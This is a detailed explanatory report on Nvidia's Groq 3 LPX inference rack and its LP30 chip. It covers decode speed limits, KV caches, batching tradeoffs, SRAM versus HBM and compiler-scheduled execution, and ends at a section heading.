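# Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX inference accelerator and its entry into full production in August 2026

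## What Nvidia announced and how language models generate text

On August 24, 2026, at the Hot Chips conference in Palo Alto, California, Nvidia announced that its Groq 3 LPX was in full production. LPX is a rack of 256 chips that generates a large language model's output very quickly for each user. It works beside the racks of graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computing in AI data centers. Nvidia is selling it mainly for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, such as repairing software, by calling a language model repeatedly.

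Nvidia (2026) makes three main claims in its press release. The first is that the rack is in full production, a phrase Nvidia does not define. The second is that the rack reached 3,400 output tokens per second (a token is a word or a piece of one) on Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, a record for that model, in testing by Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures the speed of AI services. The third is that Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI work, is the first AI cloud to adopt the rack. StorageReview noted that the record compares a private pre-release Nvidia system with rivals' live public services.

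Nvidia's release does not give a price, the number of racks built or shipped, or a date when customers can start using them. On the same day, Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, said that the racks at Nebius would go live later in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026), a Chinese news report. Nebius, the first cloud customer, therefore did not yet have the machine in service when Nvidia announced full production.

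Groq 3 LPX is named after Groq, a chip startup whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025. Nvidia also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other members of his team. Groq said that the license was non-exclusive and that it would stay independent and keep running its cloud service. It now plans to be an early user of LPX. "Groq" alone means the company. The chip is the LPU, short for language processing unit, and the generation inside LPX is called either Groq 3 LPU or LP30. LPX is the whole rack. Reporters often confuse the chip with the rack. Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*, calls LPX a "new chip", though he does warn readers not to confuse Groq with Grok, the AI model from SpaceX.

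### One request to a coding assistant

Inference is running a model after it has been trained, for example to answer questions or write code. Fortune (2025), in an article on the Groq deal, described inference as the point at which AI turns from a sunk cost into a service that brings in revenue. LPX does no training and handles only part of inference.

Suppose a developer tells a coding assistant that the date parser fails on leap years and asks for a fix. The assistant's software adds standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may call (open a file, run the tests) and a large amount of the project's code, so the developer's request is a tiny fraction of the input. A small program called the tokenizer then splits all this text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a function name like parse_leap_year may be split into four or five. In this example, the input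 is 100,000 tokens long, the same length as in the test behind Nvidia's record.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers (several dozen in a large model). Each layer performs two quite different operations on a vector, and much of Nvidia's case for LPX depends on the difference between them.

The layer begins with attention, which relates the current token to earlier ones. For each token, it computes three further vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. Attention's output is the average of the values under those weights. Token i's weight is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where q is the query, kᵢ is token i's key and d is the number of entries in a key. This lets the word "leap"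 in the developer's complaint pick up information from a line of code about February 60,000 tokens earlier.

The feed-forward network (FFN) comes next. It multiplies each token's vector separately by large matrices of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and passes the result to the next layer. Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026* (2026) calls this step "stateless", meaning that, unlike attention, it needs no record of the conversation.

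The model does this in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the whole input is already available, so the model can process the 100,000 tokens in parallel, one layer at a time. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, but of a kind that GPUs do well. *Nvidia Inference*, a blog post by the engineer jianyuh (2026), describes prefill as compute-intensive, meaning that it finishes sooner on a chip that can do more calculations per second. The developer sees nothing on the screen during this phase.

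As the model processes tokens, each layer stores their keys and values in memory, in what is called the KV cache. In a model of this type, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model can compute them once and reuse them. Without the cache, it would have to process the entire input again for each new token of its answer. The cache takes up memory in proportion to the length of the text, and every conversation needs its own.

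Prefill ends by producing one new token. The model uses the last layer's output at the last position to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the likely tokens.

Then decode starts, the phase that LPX is meant to speed up. The new token goes through the layers alone, starting at the first. In every layer, attention reads the KV cache for all the tokens so far and adds one more key and value, and the FFN does its multiplications. This produces the next token, which goes through the layers the same way, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The developer therefore sees the answer appear piece by piece. A 600-token answer from a model with 40 layers takes about 24,000 passes through a layer, and in plain decode, without a draft model to predict tokens ahead, each pass must finish before the next can begin.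 Jianyuh describes decode as memory-bounded, meaning that the chips wait more for data from memory than for calculations to finish.

With an agent, the model's answer is often an instruction, such as to open a certain file, rather than a message to the developer. The assistant's software opens the file, adds the contents to the text and calls the model again. If the server has kept the KV cache, it needs to prefill only the new tokens before decoding again. In a technical post on the speed test, Nvidia describes sessions that run to hundreds of turns, with a context (the text the model must take into account) of hundreds of thousands of tokens by the end. Decode takes the largest share of the time in such work, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a live report on Nvidia's Hot Chips talk. ServeTheHome rates GPUs as great at prefill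 and "so-so at decode".

### Mixture of experts

Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts (MoE), which replaces the single FFN in a layer with many alternative ones, called experts. A small routing component selects a few experts for each token, so a model can have a huge number of weights but use only a fraction of them to process each token. All the experts still have to be in memory somewhere, because the next token may need different ones.

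As a result, the FFNs hold nearly all of the weights in such models. The Cryptonomist (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, counts 669 billion of DeepSeek R1's 685 billion weights in the FFNs, or 97.7%, and puts the share at 98.9% for Kimi K2. Both are Chinese open models. The data that grows with the conversation belongs to attention. Attention and the FFNs put very different demands on memory, so an engineer might reasonably want to run them on different machines.

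Gemma 4 31B, the model in Nvidia's speed record, is "dense" rather than MoE, meaning that every token goes through all of its 31 billion weights. Nvidia advertises LPX mainly for MoE models with a trillion weights or more, so the record involves a much smaller model of a different type.

### Speed for one user and output for everyone

To understand the announcement, it helps to distinguish two measures of speed for a machine that runs language models. Interactivity is the number of output tokens per second that one user receives. Throughput is the total number that the system produces per second for all users. Nvidia often states throughput per megawatt, as on its LPX product page, which is useful for operators whose electricity supply is limited.

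In a hypothetical example, a machine that serves 1,000 people at 30 tokens per second each has an interactivity of 30 and a throughput of 30,000. If only 20 people use it, each might get 300 tokens per second, but throughput falls to 6,000. Serving more people at once is more efficient because the machine can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to everyone's current token. That saving comes mostly from the FFN. For attention, jianyuh points out, more users barely help because the machine has to load a separate KV cache for each conversation.

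The announcement's figure of 3,400 tokens per second measures interactivity, the speed at which one answer arrives. Nvidia says so in its technical post, which gives the unrounded figure as 3,431. StorageReview writes of a "throughput level", and 凤凰网 reports that the rack can process 3,400 tokens per second, but the figure is not the output of the whole machine. Nvidia says today's most popular agentic tools run at about 60 tokens per second, so the 600-token answer takes ten seconds. At the record speed, it would take less than a fifth of a second, not counting prefill.

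Adding LPUs to GPUs eases the tradeoff operators face between the two kinds of speed but does not eliminate it. Nvidia's claim in its blog post of August 24 that the two together "are designed to eliminate the traditional tradeoff" is too strong, because the performance curves its own engineers showed at Hot Chips still slope downwards. According to ServeTheHome, LPUs raise the rate per user by up to five times at the fast end of the range, but the whole system becomes less efficient as more of the work moves to them, and GPUs alone remain the better choice where users can wait.

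### The place of LPX in the Vera Rubin platform

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's current family of data center hardware. Nvidia (2026) presented it in March as seven chips in five kinds of rack. The chips are the Rubin GPU, the Vera CPU (a general-purpose processor), the Groq 3 LPU and four others that move data around. Each rack has its own job in a request like the developer's:

| Rack | Main contents | Job |
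|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs | Training, prefill, and decode with or without LPX |
| Groq 3 LPX | 256 LPUs, in 32 trays of eight | Faster decode |
| Vera CPU | Up to 256 Vera CPUs | Running the code and tests that agents write |
| BlueField-4 STX | Storage with its own processors | Keeping KV caches for later turns |
| Spectrum-6 SPX | Network switches | Carrying data between racks |

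Nvidia calls the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack the "core" compute engine in its description of a full installation. The rack's 72 GPUs share such fast connections that software can treat them as one very large GPU. The full installation has 40 racks and 1,152 Rubin GPUs, so 16 of the racks are NVL72s and the other 24 are of the family's four other types.

LPX is an addition to NVL72. An NVL72 rack can train a model and then run all of prefill and decode without LPX. LPX racks do no training and have very little memory for their size. According to Nvidia's published specifications, an LPX rack has 128 gigabytes inside its LPUs, while an NVL72 rack has 20.7 terabytes beside its GPUs, about 160 times as much. LPX also has 12 terabytes of slower memory. In one arrangement, described in an Nvidia technical post on the platform, the GPUs handle prefill and the attention half of decode, with its large KV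 cache, while LPX handles the FFN.

Harris told reporters that the aim was not to replace GPUs and that different parts of the work call for processors of different price and power, 凤凰网 reports. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had earlier said he would give Groq chips about a quarter of the data center space meant for coding and Vera Rubin the rest, according to the same article.

A company can therefore be a Vera Rubin customer without having ordered LPX racks, and some coverage of the announcement got this wrong. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* opens by introducing LPX and then naming Nebius, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as "the first customers", but only Nebius is an LPX customer. Nvidia's blog post lists CoreWeave, another AI cloud, as a user of Spectrum-X Multiplane, a networking technology that connects Vera Rubin racks. It mentions SpaceXAI, the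 AI business of SpaceX, because the company plans to use Vera CPUs. Techzine gives the correct details further down in its article, and DataCenterNews correctly identified the LPX and networking customers from the start.

The slip is easy to understand because Nvidia's post has LPX in its headline and names all three companies in one paragraph about partners adopting parts of the platform. CoreWeave does run NVL72 racks, which Nvidia says are already working there and at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Any of these companies may order LPX later, but on August 24 Nvidia named only Nebius and Groq as its adopters.

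## Why generating text for one user is slow

A Rubin GPU can do 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit calculations per second, according to Nvidia's specifications. A dense model with 31 billion weights needs about 62 billion calculations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight, plus some more for attention. If arithmetic were the only limit, one GPU could generate roughly 280,000 tokens per second for a single user. Today's popular agentic tools generate about 60 tokens per second. They use other models and share their GPUs among many users, so the comparison is loose, but most of the gap exists because a GPU takes far longer to fetch the weights from memory than to multiply by them.

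### The bandwidth ceiling

A GPU keeps a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The processor has some memory of its own, but far too little for a whole large model. By the time it finishes the last layer it has overwritten the weights of the first, so it has to fetch them all again for the next token. Attention also needs the KV cache, which is in HBM too. If the GPU serves one user and produces one token per pass through the model, these reads set a limit:

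tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights used + bytes of KV cache)

The weights of Gemma 4 31B, the model in Nvidia's speed record, take up 31 gigabytes when each is stored in 8 bits. A Rubin GPU has an HBM bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second and needs 1.4 milliseconds to read them, so it cannot exceed about 710 tokens per second, even before counting the KV cache. Doubling the GPU's arithmetic speed would not raise this limit.

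The figure of 22 terabytes per second is a little optimistic. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* reported that Nvidia announced roughly that number in January 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that Nvidia had originally advertised 13. The firm expected the first units to ship at closer to 20 because memory suppliers were struggling to meet the target. Nvidia's product page now lists 19.2. At that speed, the ceiling for Gemma is about 620 tokens per second, and every other ceiling calculated from 22 is also 13% lower.

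The formula counts only the weights that the model uses for the token, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each one. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion of them per token, according to a comparison table in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). In plain decode for one user, it therefore reads about as much per token as Gemma does.

Engineers can also raise the limit without faster memory. One way is to store the weights in fewer bits. Google's 4-bit version of Gemma 4 31B takes up 19.2 gigabytes, which raises the limit on a Rubin GPU to about 1,150 tokens per second. The other is speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes several tokens for the main model to check together, so one read of the weights can yield more than one token.

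Real systems fall short of the ceiling, sometimes by a lot. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed one-user decode with models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs. With one of the models and a short text, the L4, which has slow memory, reached 81% of its ceiling, while the H100, with eleven times the bandwidth, reached 27%. Chen suspected the host processor, which has to launch many small programs on the GPU for every token. Launching them takes about the same time however fast the memory is, so it takes up a larger share of the time per token on a fast GPU. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of launches once and replayed it with a single command, which sped up the H100 by 26% and the L4 by only 3%. This supports the explanation, but the H100 still reached only about a third of its ceiling.

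Larger models can get closer to the bandwidth limit. In *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, Bainsla (2026) ran the 16-bit version of Gemma 4 31B on an older A100 GPU with replayed launches and three conversations of about 32,000 tokens each. Each pass read about 73 gigabytes and took 51 milliseconds. The A100's bandwidth would allow a pass in about 36 milliseconds, so the GPU achieved around 70% of the limit. Bainsla treats the run as exploratory. The 710 tokens per second for Rubin is likewise best read as a limit that a real GPU would miss by some margin.

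### How the KV cache grows

How much each token adds to the KV cache depends on the layout of the model's attention. Each layer divides attention among several "heads", which compare tokens in parallel using different queries. In most recent models, groups of query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. The size of the cache is then:

layers × KV heads × head size × 2 × bytes per number × tokens

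The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value, and the head size is how many numbers each contains. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) works this out for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number, each token adds 327,680 bytes, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs 3.3 gigabytes and one of 100,000 tokens needs 33 gigabytes. The GPU reads the whole cache again for every new token. Singh calculates that at 128,000 tokens a B200, from Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs, could produce at most 44 tokens per second from this model.

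The KV cache is a small share of the data read for short texts, but the share grows with length. In the small model Qwen3-8B, it rises from 0.5% at 512 tokens to 24.2% at about 32,000, according to *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026). For a coding agent that has loaded half a project into its context, the cache is too large for engineers to ignore.

Gemma's designers dealt with this by using sliding-window attention. In 50 of the model's 60 layers, each token can attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, so the server can discard older keys and values for those layers. The other ten layers are global and cover the whole text, so information from early in the text can still reach the current token through them. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes the pattern as five windowed layers followed by one global layer, repeated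 through the model.

The savings are large. Bainsla gives the layout of both kinds of layer, and at one byte per number the formula works out as follows:

- The ten global layers have 4 KV heads of size 512, so each token adds 40,960 bytes to their part of the cache.
- The 50 windowed layers have 16 KV heads of size 256. Their part reaches 0.42 gigabytes at 1,024 tokens and then stops growing.

| Length of text | KV cache | Read per token, with weights | Ceiling at 22 TB/s |
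|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.8 GB | 31.8 GB | 691 tokens/s |
| 100,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 35.5 GB | 619 tokens/s |
| 100,000 tokens, if all 60 layers were global in reach | 45.1 GB | 76.1 GB | 289 tokens/s |

With the windows, speed falls by only about a tenth as the context grows from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Without them, the cache at 100,000 tokens would be larger than the model. This makes Gemma an unusually easy test of long context, so a good result on it may not hold for a model that keeps the full text in every layer.

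Gemma's design allows a second memory saving. Its global layers derive the key and the value from the same numbers, so a server doesn't need to store both in full. Google DeepMind says this can shrink the global cache by up to 37.5%. In November 2026, Bainsla examined open-source serving programs, found that they still stored both in full, and built a version that does not. On one A100 with a fixed amount of memory for caches, this version could decode four conversations of about 32,000 tokens at once, compared with three for the standard software, and the GPU's total output rose from 56 to 70 tokens per second.

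### Serving many users from one read

That extra conversation raised output because all four conversations share each read of the weights. Engineers call this batching, and the number of users is the batch size. Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that each step multiplies a matrix of weights by a single vector when there is one user, and by a second matrix made up of the users' vectors when there is a batch.

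Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a chip does for each byte it reads from memory. With 8-bit weights, the intensity is 2 for one user, since each one-byte weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and 20 for ten users. To use its full arithmetic capacity, a Rubin GPU needs an intensity of about 800, which is its 17.5 quadrillion calculations per second divided by the 22 trillion bytes it can read per second. A single user therefore uses about one four-hundredth of that capacity.

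Prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, is limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth, even with one user. The chip uses each block of weights for thousands of input tokens at once, so arithmetic intensity is in the thousands.

Batching 400 users together would use the whole chip, but their separate KV caches can need more memory than the chip has. At 100,000 tokens each, 400 users of Gemma would need 1,800 gigabytes of cache, and one Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory.

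Larger batches also reduce the text length at which the GPU starts to read more cache than weights. For Llama 3 70B, Singh calculates that this length is 427,000 tokens with one user and 13,400 tokens each with 32 users. With 256 users it is 1,700 tokens each, which is shorter than many prompts. Singh concludes that no batch size can make arithmetic the limit on long-context decode. At 128,000 tokens, the model does only 8 to about 11 calculations per byte, whatever the batch size, while arithmetic becomes the limit on a B200 only at 281.

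Mixture-of-experts models weaken the benefit of batching further. If two users' tokens need different experts, the GPU has to fetch both sets of weights and uses each set for only one user's token. The saving returns once the batch is large enough for every expert to process several tokens.

### The tradeoff as a curve

Batching slows each user down because every pass through the model has to read everyone else's cache too. If the weights take up W bytes and each user's cache takes up K bytes, a pass for b users reads W + b×K bytes. Each user gets at most bandwidth ÷ (W + b×K) tokens per second, and all users together get at most b times that.

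Suppose a single Rubin GPU runs Gemma for users with 100,000 tokens of context each. One user alone can get up to 619 tokens per second, which is also the GPU's total output. With eight users, each gets up to 328 and the total rises to about 2,600. With 56 users, the memory is practically full. Each user then gets about 77 tokens per second, an eighth of the single-user speed, and the total is 4,300, seven times the single-user output.

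On a chart with interactivity on the horizontal axis and throughput on the vertical axis, these points form a curve that slopes down from the 56 users on the left to the single user on the right. If these are the best the machine can do, the curve is its Pareto frontier, where improving one measure means giving up some of the other. A badly configured server sits below the curve and could improve both. Nvidia's version of the chart has throughput per megawatt on the vertical axis.

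Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, call batch size the main way to move along the curve on given hardware. Changing something else, such as the context length, shifts the curve itself. With 10,000 tokens of context instead of 100,000, the same 56 users could each get 284 tokens per second, or 15,900 in total, because their caches would be much smaller.

Changing the hardware also shifts the curve, by different amounts at different points. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack produced 20 times the throughput of the older H100 when each user got 40 tokens per second, and 100 times when each got 120. A single average speedup would have hidden most of that difference. A company advertising a new machine can also quote the point on the curve that makes it look best.

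At the right-hand end, the batch is already down to one user and cannot be reduced further. A single GPU running Gemma with a 100,000-token context can give that user at most 619 tokens per second without speculative decoding or smaller weights. Going faster takes more memory bandwidth, either from several GPUs working on the same token or from faster memory.

### SRAM and HBM

The LP30, the chip inside LPX, takes the second approach. Its working memory is SRAM on the processor chip itself, and it has no HBM. Nvidia gives the SRAM's size as 500 megabytes and its bandwidth as 150 terabytes per second.

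| Per chip | LP30 (SRAM) | Rubin GPU (HBM) |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.5 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 3.3 microseconds | 13 milliseconds |
| 8-bit calculations per second | 1.2 quadrillion | 17.5 quadrillion |
| Calculations per byte needed to stay busy | 8 | about 800 |

The LP30 has about seven times the GPU's memory bandwidth and less than a five-hundredth of its memory capacity. A GPU with full HBM that must read all of it on every pass can make only 76 passes per second, which is roughly the rate the 56 users ended up with. An LP30 could read its entire memory 300,000 times per second.

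The LP30 also has only about a fourteenth of the GPU's 8-bit arithmetic capacity, but this is less of a drawback for decode than it sounds. The LP30 needs only eight calculations per byte to stay busy, compared with 400 for the GPU, and four users sharing 8-bit weights would provide those eight. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) recommends four directions to chip researchers, which concern larger memories, faster memories and quicker connections between chips rather than arithmetic.

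SRAM is fast because it shares a piece of silicon with the circuits that do the calculations. Data travels a very short distance, and the chip can read from many separate blocks of memory at the same time. Data from HBM has to cross from one chip to another through a limited number of connections. But sharing the silicon also limits how much SRAM a chip can hold, because the memory takes up area that could be used for arithmetic, and manufacturing equipment limits the chip to about 858 square millimeters. An SRAM cell also normally needs six transistors to hold one bit, whereas the DRAM in an HBM stack needs one transistor and a capacitor. HBM isn't confined to the area of one chip because manufacturers can stack memory chips. A stack of twelve holds 36 gigabytes, and a GPU can have eight stacks around it.

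Better manufacturing will not help much. Each new process used to shrink SRAM along with everything else, but Xie and colleagues report that this has almost stopped. The most common 3-nanometer process makes SRAM cells no smaller than those made by the 5-nanometer process before it. They cite Cerebras, which builds a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer and devotes half of it to SRAM. When Cerebras moved from a 7-nanometer to a 5-nanometer process, the number of logic transistors grew by about 50%, but the memory grew only from 40 to 44 gigabytes. The whole wafer-sized chip therefore holds little more memory than one stack of HBM.

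Each chip has only half a gigabyte of SRAM, so running a language model from SRAM alone takes many chips. Gemma's 31 gigabytes of weights would fill 62 LP30s. One user's cache at 100,000 tokens would bring the number to 72, with no room for other data or a second user. A model with a trillion weights would need about 2,000 chips, or eight full racks, and Counterpoint Research also says that models of this size require several racks. Mixture-of-experts models use this expensive memory poorly, because most of it would hold experts that a given token does not use. ServeTheHome reports that the LP30 supports nothing smaller than 8 bits, so it cannot save space by using 4-bit weights, as a Rubin GPU can. Nvidia plans to add its 4-bit format in a successor due in 2027.

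If each of the 72 chips holds a different part of the model and the token passes through them in order, only one chip is reading at any moment, so one user gets the bandwidth of a single chip. The ceiling for Gemma at 100,000 tokens is then 150 terabytes per second divided by 35.5 gigabytes, or about 4,200 tokens per second. That is seven times the ceiling for one Rubin GPU, entirely because the memory is faster. To go higher, several chips have to share the work of each layer and read their portions at the same time.

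GPUs can do this as well. The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack have a combined bandwidth of 1,400 terabytes per second, enough in theory for 39,000 tokens per second on the same task. Comparing the record of 3,431 with one GPU's limit of 619 is therefore a little unfair, because the record comes from a system of many chips. A rack of GPUs stays far below its theoretical figure because the chips must combine their results in every layer. With very small batches, according to Nvidia, this coordination can take more time than dividing the work saves.

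## How the LP30 chip works

The LP30 can read 150 terabytes per second from its own memory, but that speed helps only if data reaches the multipliers in a steady flow. Groq's engineers left most of this job to their compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the chip. It works out in advance where every piece of data will be on every clock cycle.

Most of the public detail concerns Groq's first chip, the Tensor Streaming Processor, which Abts, Ross and colleagues (2020) described in *Think Fast* while working at Groq. The LP30 descends directly from that chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Nvidia describes the LP30 as having the same modules and 320-byte vector but gives far fewer dimensions and cycle counts, so most of those figures have to come from the first chip.

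### Strips of memory and arithmetic

An ordinary multi-core processor repeats one complete core many times. Abts and colleagues instead separated the core's parts and grouped them by function. Their chip consists of vertical strips that each do one kind of work. Data flows sideways across the strips, while instructions move up them from the bottom edge of the chip. Abts and colleagues compare this to an assembly line, with the strips as operators and the data passing by on a conveyor belt.

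The belt carries data in vectors of 320 bytes, the unit used for every memory access, calculation and transfer to another chip. One vector holds 320 8-bit numbers, and 320 16-bit numbers fill two. Language models use much longer vectors. A token's vector in DeepSeek R1 has 7,168 entries, so at 8 bits per entry it takes up 23 of the chip's vectors, with the last partly empty.

The memory module (MEM) is the LP30's 500 megabytes of SRAM. It is flat, meaning it has only one level. Most processors have several levels of cache, small fast memories in which the hardware automatically keeps copies of recently used data. The LP30 has no caches, and the compiler gives every weight and intermediate result a fixed address. On the first chip, the memory consisted of 88 strips that could all work at once.

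The matrix module (MXM) does nearly all the arithmetic. It contains square grids of circuits that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum. The first chip had four 320-by-320 grids, each of which could hold 102,400 weights.

The vector module (VXM) handles operations that treat each entry separately, such as adding two vectors or converting numbers between formats. On the first chip, it had 16 small arithmetic units for each of the 320 positions, or 5,120 in total. The compiler can chain several units, so a number can go through a series of operations without returning to memory in between.

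The switch module (SXM) rearranges the entries of a vector. Without it, data would move only left and right, so the tenth entry of a vector would always stay in the tenth row. According to *What the Heck is a Groq?*, an article on the processor website XPU.pub, the module also connects the strips to the chip's external links.

From left to right, the first chip had a matrix module, a switch module, memory, the vector module in the middle, and then the first three again in reverse order. Between the strips are stream registers, tiny stores that hold a value for one clock cycle. Each cycle, every vector moves to the next register, until a strip replaces it with a new result or it runs off the edge of the chip.

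### One matrix-vector product

In decode, the FFN multiplies one token's vector by large matrices of weights. The first matrix in one of DeepSeek R1's experts is 7,168 by 2,048, according to StorageReview. A grid holds only 320 by 320 weights, so the compiler has to cut this matrix into 23 × 7 = 161 blocks. The first chip would process a block like this:

1. The weights are already in SRAM before the program starts. The compiler has spread the block over 16 memory strips so that all 16 can supply it at the same time.
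2. Each of these strips puts one vector of weights on the belt per cycle. That makes 5,120 weights per cycle, so filling the grid takes 20 cycles.
3. Another memory strip sends the matching 320 entries of the token's vector to the grid.
4. The matrix module multiplies each entry by its row of weights and adds up the products column by column. The 320 sums come out after another 20 cycles, as 32-bit numbers to preserve precision.
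5. These sums cover only 320 of the token's 7,168 entries. Accumulators at the edge of the grid add them to the results from the other 22 blocks that contribute to the same outputs.
6. The totals flow to the vector module, which applies the expert's activation function (a fixed curve that makes the layer more than plain multiplication) and converts the results back to 8 bits.
7. If the next operation needs the entries in another order, or another chip needs them, the vector passes through the switch module.
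8. A memory strip takes the finished vector off the belt and stores it.

Loading and multiplying take about 40 cycles, plus travel time. At the first chip's clock speed of 900 megahertz, 40 cycles last 44 billionths of a second. The steps for different blocks overlap, and the next block of weights can wait in a buffer beside the grid.

When the chip serves a single user, about 95% of a grid's arithmetic capacity goes unused. A full grid can accept a new input vector every cycle, but one user's token supplies only one vector per block of weights, and each block takes 20 cycles to load. The first chip's four grids together held 409,600 weights, less than 0.2% of what fit in its SRAM, so running a large model means reloading them constantly. XPU.pub's description of a Groq chip as loading the weights once and then streaming tokens through them applies to a batch of tokens passing through one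 block.

This affects the speed limits one can calculate for the LP30. On the first chip, the SRAM could supply 55 terabytes per second, but the belts could carry only about 20, counting both operands and results. Nvidia's specifications for the LP30 list 150 terabytes per second for the SRAM and no figure for the belts. If the belts again carry less than the SRAM can supply, one chip cannot feed its multipliers at the full 150, and the ceiling of 4,200 tokens per second for Gemma on chips that take turns is too high.

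### Arithmetic and number formats

The LP30 performs its 1.2 quadrillion calculations per second (1.2 petaflops) on numbers in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. FP8 uses some of its bits for the size of a number and the rest for its digits, and covers a wide range of values with little precision. The first chip's matrix module used FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format, and INT8, which stores whole numbers from -128 to 127.

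The published numbers suggest that the LP30 has the same number of multipliers as the first Groq chip and runs them faster. With 409,600 multipliers, each doing one multiplication and one addition per cycle, the first chip reached 737 trillion calculations per second at 900 megahertz. Nvidia's figure for a rack of 256 LP30 chips is 315 petaflops, or 1.23 per chip. The same 409,600 multipliers would reach 1.23 petaflops at 1.5 gigahertz. Nvidia's specifications list neither the clock speed nor the size of the multiplier grids, so this remains an inference. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) attributes most of the increase to a newer manufacturing process, which fits this inference.

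The LP30 can also work in FP16 by pairing neighboring 8-bit lanes, according to XPU.pub. In a Hot Chips talk, *The Groq Software-defined Scale-out Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor*, Abts, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that each matrix module on the first chip could run two 320 by 320 products in INT8 but only one of half that size in FP16, which cut the speed to a quarter. If the LP30 works the same way, it reaches about 0.3 petaflops in FP16. A model with 16-bit weights also takes up twice as much memory as one with 8-bit weights. For this chip, 8-bit weights are therefore the better choice wherever a model's accuracy allows.

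The vector module is less restricted. On the first chip, it could also calculate with 32-bit numbers, including FP32, which is useful for steps where rounding errors would accumulate. Patel and colleagues expect the LP35, the successor with 4-bit arithmetic, to change little else.

### A timetable for every clock cycle

Groq calls its approach deterministic execution. Before the program runs, the compiler fixes the cycle on which each operation will start on every unit of the chip. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* reports that the schedule goes down to single 320-byte vectors.

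The LP30 can follow such an exact timetable only because its designers left out every circuit that could change the timing during a run. It has no cache, which would make a read fast when the data is there and slow when it is not. It has no out-of-order execution, which lets a processor start a later instruction early if an earlier one is stuck. It has no branch prediction, which guesses which way a program will go at a fork and loses time when the guess is wrong. It also has no arbiters on its internal paths to choose which of two competing requests goes first.

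Abts and colleagues explain the method with the addition of two vectors, X and Y. It takes four instructions: read X, read Y, add, and write the result. Suppose X is in a memory strip ten steps to the left of the vector module and Y in one six steps to its right, and suppose that each read or addition takes one cycle. The compiler could then produce this timetable:

| Cycle | Strip | Operation |
|---|---|---|
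| 0 | Memory, ten steps to the left | Read X |
| 4 | Memory, six steps to the right | Read Y |
| 11 | Vector module | Add X and Y as they arrive |
| 17 | Memory, five steps away | Write the result |

The read of Y starts four cycles after the read of X because Y has four fewer steps to travel. The compiler creates this delay by inserting a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing for a given number of cycles. The hardware does not track where a vector came from or where it should go, so if the delay were off by one cycle, the vector module would add X to whatever else was passing at that moment.

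Since a vector moves one step per cycle, the compiler can calculate its travel time by subtracting one position from another. Igor Arsovski, formerly Groq's chief architect and now at Nvidia, has explained that data will be exactly ten steps away after ten cycles, StorageReview reports. On a conventional on-chip network, data can take several routes and queue at junctions, so the compiler would have to simulate the traffic to work out the travel time.

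In practice, an instruction reaches different parts of the vector at different times. Each strip of the first chip was 20 tiles high, and each tile handled 16 of the 320 entries. An instruction moved up one tile per cycle, so the top 16 entries were processed 19 cycles after the bottom 16. The data moving across the chip was staggered in the same way. According to StorageReview, instructions on the LP30 enter from both the top and the bottom and flow toward the middle, which would roughly halve this lag.

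The first chip had 144 instruction queues, and the compiler had to schedule them together. A signal that takes 35 cycles starts every queue at the same moment. After that, the strips need no further synchronization, because the schedule guarantees that each result is ready when another strip needs it. The compiler also schedules instruction fetches so that the queues never run empty.

Nvidia's engineers stepped through a schedule for the LP30 at Hot Chips in August 2026. ServeTheHome reports that they emphasized that the chip can run several threads, or separate sequences of instructions, at once. In the example of X and Y, the two memory strips are free again after one cycle, so they can start supplying the next addition long before the first has finished.

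### How a GPU copes with the same delays

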